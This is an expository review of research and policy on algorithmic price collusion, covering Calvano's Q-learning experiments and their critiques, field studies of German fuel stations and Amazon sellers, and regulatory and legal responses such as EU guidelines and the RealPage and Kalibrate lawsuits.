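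In the conclusion of their 2023 article, Calvano and colleagues respond to Epivent and Lambin. They maintain that the collusion is still genuine, since a grim trigger also punishes any departure from the agreed price, including a rise. But they find it puzzling that agents would learn this by trial and error, and leave it for further research. In their 2020 online appendix, they had also noted that punishment was milder after rises than after large cuts. The audit's averages are consistent with a small difference, as the rival's price fell by 0.30 after a cut and by about 0.27 after a rise. Punishing rises is compatible with collusion in theory, but makes it less likely that the agents learned the response specifically to deter undercutting.

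### Does the return to high prices show punishment?

Once two agents are frozen, each of the 225 possible price pairs determines the next. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of agents, every starting pair of prices eventually led to the same long-run price or cycle. Prices would therefore have recovered after any disturbance, whether or not it was a price cut. Calvano and colleagues had observed much the same in 2020 and concluded that the agents had learned to restart cooperation.

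Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compared the trained agents with agents whose tables were filled at random. The random pairs returned to their earlier prices in 70 percent of trials, after 14 periods on average, while the trained pairs did so in 99 percent, after about 5. Training made the recovery faster and more reliable, but the recovery is not evidence of why prices fell in the first place.

The 2020 paper's main argument against a mechanical return was that prices overshoot, falling further after a small cut before they recover. Overshooting rules out a smooth drift back to the old price, but prices could still return mechanically through a table of separate entries, because neighbouring entries need not be similar and the route back can pass through much lower prices.

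The low prices are systematic, so they still need an explanation. In the 2020 results, the rival's price fell on average to roughly 1.5 to 1.6, whatever the long-run price had been. Punishment is one explanation, but early training may be another. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against a rival choosing at random is about 1.58. The starting values are calculated as if the rival chose this way, so each agent initially prefers 1.58 in every situation, and it could keep a similar price in situations it rarely meets later.

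Later updates replace most of the starting values, so those values cannot fully explain the response, although many of the updates happen while the rival is still choosing largely at random. Whatever its origin, the response makes a single price cut unprofitable. Overshooting is consistent with punishment but does not prove that the agents learned to punish.

### Agents with unfamiliar rivals

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso rematched frozen agents from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In the 2020 rematching test, the agents kept learning and partly recovered. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn had earlier rematched frozen agents in a version with 20 prices, and prices fell on average to the competitive level. They attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted too closely to their training partners.

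Prices stayed high after rematching when Eschenbaum and colleagues let each agent see only its own last price. But those agents could not see a rival cut its price, so direct retaliation cannot explain the high prices.

The failure of rematched pairs does not by itself rule out punishment within the original pairs, because two agents that punish departures from different prices would each punish the other's normal price. But agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better when rematched, with an index of 0.138, so they had evidently not learned a general rule for protecting that price.

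Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched the agents with a programmed grim trigger that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents undercut it, which ended cooperation for good. This is further evidence that the agents cannot recognise an unfamiliar threat, but it is weaker evidence of how they respond to the partner they trained with. Another of their tests is less convincing. They found only a weak correlation, 0.18, between the agents' responses and the prices that would maximise current profit, but a grim trigger would not closely follow those prices either.

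### Why the equilibrium results differ

The two studies seem to contradict each other. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues reported mutual best replies in about half the sessions and an average loss of 0.2 percent, while the audit found mutual best replies in one of 1,024 pairs.

Training accounts for part of the difference. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained each pair for two million periods and restarted it from random prices every 10,000. Calvano and colleagues trained theirs without restarts until their strategies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs this way, the average gain from the best plan fell from 17.5 to 10.4 percent. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the remaining gain is far above 0.2 percent.

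The other possible reason is that the studies defined a best reply differently. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 2020 test allowed an agent to change one price and then required it to return to its learned strategy. Their own test lets the agent change every later price as well. An agent can pass the first test and fail the second if its strategy responds badly in situations that rarely arise. Changing one price may gain nothing by itself but lead to one of these situations, where further changes would raise the agent's profit.

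The 2020 figures could be consistent with this. With a δ of 0.95, the weights on all present and future periods add up to 20, so a plan whose steps each gained about 0.9 percent of total discounted profit would gain 17.5 percent altogether. Calvano and colleagues reported an average loss of 1.8 percent across all 225 situations. That loss is large enough to be compatible with the audit if it measures single changes, but it conflicts with the audit if it already measures the best possible plan.

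The description of the 2020 method supports both readings. Calvano and colleagues write that they solved "a system of linear equations", which fits a test of single changes, because in such a test the agent's later prices are already fixed. Finding the best plan is not a linear problem, since it requires choosing the most valuable price in every situation. But they also call the result a best response to the rival's strategy, and in their online appendix they measure the loss against "the maximum theoretical payoff" from such a response. Running both calculations on the same trained agents would settle the question.

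The single-change reading fits the numbers more easily. If it is correct, the 2020 test did not establish that half the sessions were equilibria, since an equilibrium must also withstand longer plans. The test also did not support the authors' conclusion that even a very smart opponent could gain little by exploiting the agents. In practice, though, an opponent would have to discover the profitable plan without seeing the agent's table, and the agent might learn to respond.

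On this evidence, the collusion is genuine in a limited sense, because a simple price cut usually lowers the seller's profit. It is spurious in that the agents miss more complicated strategies that would earn them more.

### High prices without threats

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues challenged the assumption behind the dispute so far, that high prices must come from either threats or mistakes. In their model, one seller first installs a no-regret algorithm, which over time earns nearly as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. The second seller then chooses the pricing policy that maximises its profit against that algorithm.

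Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices can end up close to the monopoly level even if the second seller draws its prices from a fixed distribution. This policy cannot contain a threat, because it never reacts to the rival. The first seller's algorithm does respond to experience, but only to improve its own profit, not to punish. The result does not explain what Calvano's agents learned, because they use a different algorithm and learn at the same time. But it shows that prices can be high without punishment, even when sellers pursue their own profit competently. The researchers suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases.

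## Evidence from real markets and the effect on competition policy

Researchers who run a simulation know the competitive price and can read each program's strategy. In real markets, researchers usually see only prices, because firms rarely disclose what software they use. The best-known field study covers petrol stations in Germany, where the law requires stations to disclose their prices.

### German petrol stations

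Pricing software became widely available to German fuel stations in 2017. Vendors advertised programs that learn from past prices, sales and costs, and reported that most customers let the software set prices without human intervention. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured how stations' margins, the gap between the price of fuel and its cost, changed.

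The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe the method in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The team tracked how many times a day each station changed its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest breaks in at least two of these measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, which fits the arrival of the software.

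Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, since a manager might install the software because the local market is already changing. The researchers therefore relied on decisions made at the brand's headquarters, which may subsidise new technology. They could not observe those decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy. The method works only if a brand's decision affects a station's margin through the software alone.

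Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent on average, but stations without a local competitor saw no measurable increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted, by almost 40 percent compared with markets where none had. Earlier estimates, reported in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), were lower, at 9 percent on average and 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted. Even on those figures, universal adoption would cost German drivers nearly 500 million euros a year.

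This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too. But the study cannot show how competition weakened, because the researchers observed prices but not the programs that set them.

Two findings fit learned collusion. In the earlier version of the study, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, as might happen if the programs needed time to learn. Adopters also became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to answer a price rise. The study uses speed of response to identify adopters, which explains part of the faster response but not the difference between cuts and rises. However, a program with a fixed instruction to match price cuts would produce that difference without learning.

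Neighbouring stations may also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that software from the Danish company a2i Systems spread widely in Germany. A shared supplier could coordinate its customers' prices, or pass information between them, without the programs having learned to collude. Clark and Ershov want authorities to take a census of the software that stations use, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

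*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses Swedish data on which station used which software and when, information the German team lacked. Only a handful of stations used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed prices much more often than before, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. Programs that follow fixed rules were common, and in markets with two stations, algorithms appeared to respond to price cuts faster than people did. A quick response to undercutting is therefore weak evidence of learning. With so few AI stations, the Swedish data provide little evidence about what happens when all local rivals use AI, which is where the German increase appeared.

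### Amazon sellers

Pricing software has both lowered and raised prices on Amazon. Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that sellers who started using it cut their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by nearly 10 percent. Software companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. When a seller with fewer than six serious competitors adopted one, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent.

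Musolff's model implies that prices could rise much further if more sellers used these strategies, and that the average price over a cycle could reach the monopoly price. The cycles were still rare in the data. They also differ from the behaviour in Calvano's experiments, because people designed and sold the resets.

Firms may also decline to use such software, or overrule it. In the laboratory experiment *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants chose whether to adopt a pricing algorithm. The researchers found only limited evidence that the algorithms encouraged collusion. Participants repeatedly overrode the algorithm's decisions and undercut algorithmic prices, which discouraged others from adopting it. The researchers think this result may understate the danger, since firms would be keener to use collusive software if they expected it to be profitable.

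### Calvano's view of the risk

Calvano and his co-authors began writing about policy before any of this field evidence existed. In *Algorithmic Pricing* (2019), a survey of research in law, economics and computer science, Calvano, Denicolò, Calzolari and colleagues concluded that the traditional tools against collusion may need rethinking if algorithms sustain collusion better than people do.

By July 2020, Calvano and his colleagues could draw on their own experiment and the first draft of the German study. In *Algorithmic Collusion: A Real Problem for Competition Policy?*, they called autonomous collusion a real risk whose seriousness was still hard to assess. Like Ezrachi and Stucke, they distinguished it from cases in which people choose to collude and software only helps, for instance when competitors hand their pricing to the same company or a programmer writes cooperation into the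 code. A learning program might collude without its owner intending or knowing about it, and the four economists thought this could hardly count as a crime.

Calvano and his coauthors questioned the usual case for tolerating tacit collusion, which rests partly on the lack of a good remedy, since people cannot forget how to collude. An authority that suspects a pricing program can demand a copy and test it in a simulated version of the market. If the program tends to collude, the authority can order the firm to stop using it.

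The argument that software will collude more often than people is weaker. Calvano and colleagues admitted that they had no clear evidence for it and relied on an analogy with chess and Go, where learning programs outplay humans. They expected smarter programs to collude even better. But a chess program succeeds by beating its opponent, while collusion requires both sides to gain. In Frick's later experiments, a more advanced learning method earned lower profits than Q-learning.

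### A ban on collusive pricing rules

In November 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues joined Harrington in proposing a change to the law. Their *Science* paper, *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, divides human collusion into three stages: managers communicate, adopt a reward-punishment scheme as their pricing rule, and then charge high prices.

Courts look for communication because the other stages of collusion are hard to prove. To show that a price is too high, a court would need to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that are difficult to measure. The pricing rule exists only in the managers' heads. If the threat of a price war works, nobody undercuts, so there is no price war to observe. Even a visible price war might have an innocent cause, such as falling costs. A recorded meeting is much better evidence. In 1994 the FBI secretly taped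 members of a cartel in lysine, an animal feed additive, conspiring in a Hawaiian hotel room.

Programs that learn to collude do not communicate, so they leave no messages that could serve as evidence. Under American and European law, courts also look for a "meeting of minds" or something similar, which they could not find here without deciding that software has a mind. Calvano and his four co-authors concluded that an authority could do nothing about this kind of collusion even if it discovered it.

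Calvano and his coauthors propose prohibiting the collusive pricing rule itself and testing programs for it. The test would follow the 2020 experiment, which forced one program to cut its price and observed whether its rival retaliated. The low prices in the resulting price war would count as evidence of collusion because they punish the price cut, and such a war never happens in normal trading.

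Before authorities could enforce such a ban, researchers would have to work out which rules to prohibit. The proposal is to produce collusion in realistic simulated markets, where the experimenter knows the competitive price, and then examine the strategies behind it. Economic theory and past cartels suggest looking for retaliation, matching price changes, and stronger responses to price cuts than to price rises. Researchers would then try to constrain the programs so they cannot learn these rules, much as computer scientists try to prevent racial and gender bias.

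Calvano and his coauthors suggest that US enforcers use Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. They cite *U.S. v. Michael Coscia*, a 2017 case about automated trading, as a precedent for outlawing particular programmed rules. Legislators could also make firms responsible for whatever their programs learn, which would give firms a reason to monitor those programs.

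Later experiments have made the testing look harder. Sellers who care only about current profit also lower their prices somewhat when a rival does, so a test has to separate retaliation from ordinary competition. The Q-learning agents also responded to price rises almost as strongly as to cuts, so a test that looked for a marked difference between the two responses might clear the agents on which Calvano and colleagues based their proposal. Because those agents behave differently with unfamiliar rivals, an authority would also need every competitor's program and an accurate model of their market.

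Calvano and his coauthors expected some of these difficulties in their *Science* paper, including the problem of turning a collusive property into a workable test, the opacity of the programs, and the risk of losing the benefits of faster pricing. Assad, Calvano and colleagues were even more cautious in 2021. They wrote that it was too early to recommend specific policies and that banning pricing algorithms could do more harm than good. They wanted regulators first to find out which competitors use the same algorithm supplier, and perhaps to gain access to programs and their training data.

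### Changing the rules of a marketplace

A marketplace can also make collusion less attractive without proving that it exists. Assad, Calvano and colleagues describe simulations by Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest in which sellers use Q-learning and a platform decides which of several competing products to show shoppers.

Under the simpler policy, the platform shows only the products with the lowest prices. This gives each seller a strong reason to undercut the others, but shoppers have fewer products to choose from. When sellers valued future profit highly, prices sometimes stayed so high that the loss of choice outweighed the savings.

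A second policy also protects a seller from retaliation. If the seller cuts its price today, the platform gives it an advantage in later periods, so shoppers still see its product even when rivals undercut it slightly. Retaliation then costs the seller less, and the threat of it is much less effective at deterring price cuts. Prices fell substantially under this policy, and shoppers benefited across a wide range of settings.

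Whether a platform would want to do this depends partly on its fees. A platform that charges a fixed amount per item gains when lower prices increase sales. If it takes a share of revenue instead, it may lose, because the sellers' total revenue fell in the simulations, although lower prices might attract enough new shoppers to make up for the loss.

### Is a new law necessary?

In February 2020, Schrepel argued in *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law* that algorithmic collusion owed its popularity as a subject to academic fashion. No authority had measured how often it occurred, and a search for the phrase "algorithmic collusion" in an American legal database found no cases. Schrepel also called it "old wine in new bottles", a faster way of doing what cartels have always done. If a program colluded on its own, lawyers could assign liability to the firm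 that used it or the company that wrote it.

It was fair at the time to complain that measurements were lacking, and the German study provides them for only one market. The argument about liability is less convincing. It concerns who should be liable for an offence, but tacit collusion is generally not an offence, so there may be no liability to assign.

Timo Klein, an economist who had run similar Q-learning experiments, took a position between the two. In *(Mis)understanding Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), he replied that a shortage of cases might only show that the conduct is hard to detect. He also addressed the lack of a remedy. The American judge Stephen Breyer had explained in 1988 that courts tolerate tacit collusion because they cannot sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals' likely reactions. Klein argued that with software, a court may be able to examine how the program reacts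 and base an order on what it finds.

Klein nevertheless thought that immediate worries about autonomous collusion were overblown. The programs needed long periods of costly experimentation and a stable market, and might have to relearn after a new competitor arrived or demand shifted. Training in a simulation could eventually overcome these problems. Until then, Klein wanted market studies and more data, and warned against rules covering pricing algorithms in every industry.

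Some lawyers now argue that current law can cover learned collusion. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that existing American antitrust law can do so because the assumptions behind the tolerance of tacit collusion do not hold for algorithms. If courts accepted this argument, the change that Calvano and colleagues want would not require a new statute, but courts would still have to distinguish collusion from ordinary competition.

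### The response of competition authorities

Authorities were worried about algorithms before Calvano's group published its experiment. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion in June 2017. That year Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, warned companies against "hiding behind a computer program". These warnings drew on legal scholarship such as Ezrachi and Stucke's.

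Clark and Ershov report that Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, called for further monitoring in 2018. The commission suggested that if algorithms turned out to spread collusion, firms accused of prohibited conduct might have to prove that their software had not contributed, and software suppliers might also become liable. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that further evidence of algorithms coordinating "of their own accord" might require a new legal approach. In November 2019, the French and German competition authorities published a joint study, *Algorithms and Competition*, when drafts of Calvano's experiment were already circulating.

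In January 2021 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described collusion as "an increasingly significant risk" if complex pricing algorithms became widespread. The experiment and the first German results had appeared by then, so they could have influenced the CMA, but the timing alone does not show that they did. The European Commission had also considered a new power to intervene in markets prone to tacit collusion, including those that algorithms had made more transparent. Calvano and colleagues cited that proposal in *Science* as a sign that authorities were preparing to act.

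The European Commission returned to the subject on 3 September 2026 in its *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty*. Article 102 prohibits firms from abusing a dominant position, which several firms can hold together without an agreement. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* explains that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination. According to the guidelines, enforcement may still be justified in some situations, for instance where firms use algorithms.

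This is narrower than a ban on algorithmic collusion, because the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out competitors. Programs that only kept prices high would not breach them for that reason alone. The guidelines are also weak evidence of Calvano's influence, because the European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* (2026) gives EU court rulings and the Commission's own experience as their basis.

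A curriculum vitae on the AGCM website describes Calvano as an expert consultant to Italian and foreign competition authorities, without linking that work to pricing algorithms. He and five co-authors also reviewed past decisions on mergers in digital markets for the CMA, a separate subject.

### Lawsuits over shared software

Current American cases mostly concern competitors that use the same supplier of pricing software. RealPage sells software that helps landlords set rents, and the US Justice Department accused it of helping them raise rents together. The department has settled with RealPage, but litigation continues. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports a proposed settlement with another large landlord and a ruling that lets a group of states pursue RealPage and three landlords.

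In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a similar private lawsuit against hotels in Atlantic City. According to the complaint, the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same platform, knew that their competitors did too, and usually followed its recommendations. The court decided only that these allegations were enough for the case to proceed. Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, has told companies to check whether their pricing tools pool competitors' non-public information or feed it back into prices.

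When firms pool data, each chooses to share its own and can know that its rivals are doing the same. Prosecutors may be able to use this to support a finding of agreement, even if the firms never speak to each other. Calvano's experiments lack this kind of evidence because the Q-learning agents shared no such data.

In June 2026, drivers in California sued Marathon, Circle K, BP and other petrol station operators over their use of Kalibrate, a fuel-pricing program. According to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), the lawsuit alleges that the operators share confidential cost and sales data with Kalibrate, which discourages them from undercutting competitors by warning of a "downward spiral". A "restoration" tool allegedly helps nearly all the stations in an area raise prices sharply at the same time. The lawsuit covers more than 1,700 stations.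 No court has yet ruled on the claims.

A lawsuit over gas stations' use of Kalibrate's pricing software is an early test of AB 325, a law that California's governor signed in 2025 to confirm that the state's antitrust rules apply to pricing algorithms. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* quotes the complaint, which describes Kalibrate in the statute's terms as software "used by two or more persons" that draws on competitor data. That wording fits a shared product, but it probably wouldn't cover two sellers that each developed their own learning program, even if each program tracked the other seller's prices.

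None of these cases alleges that independent programs learned to collude by themselves. Amazon's repricing tools come closer. According to The Sling, a competition policy website, they involve no obvious sharing of sensitive data, but their vendors advertise that the tools avoid price wars and look for chances to raise prices. A prosecutor could use such advertising as evidence of the vendor's intent. If two sellers' programs had learned on their own to keep prices high, the main evidence would be how each program responds to the other.
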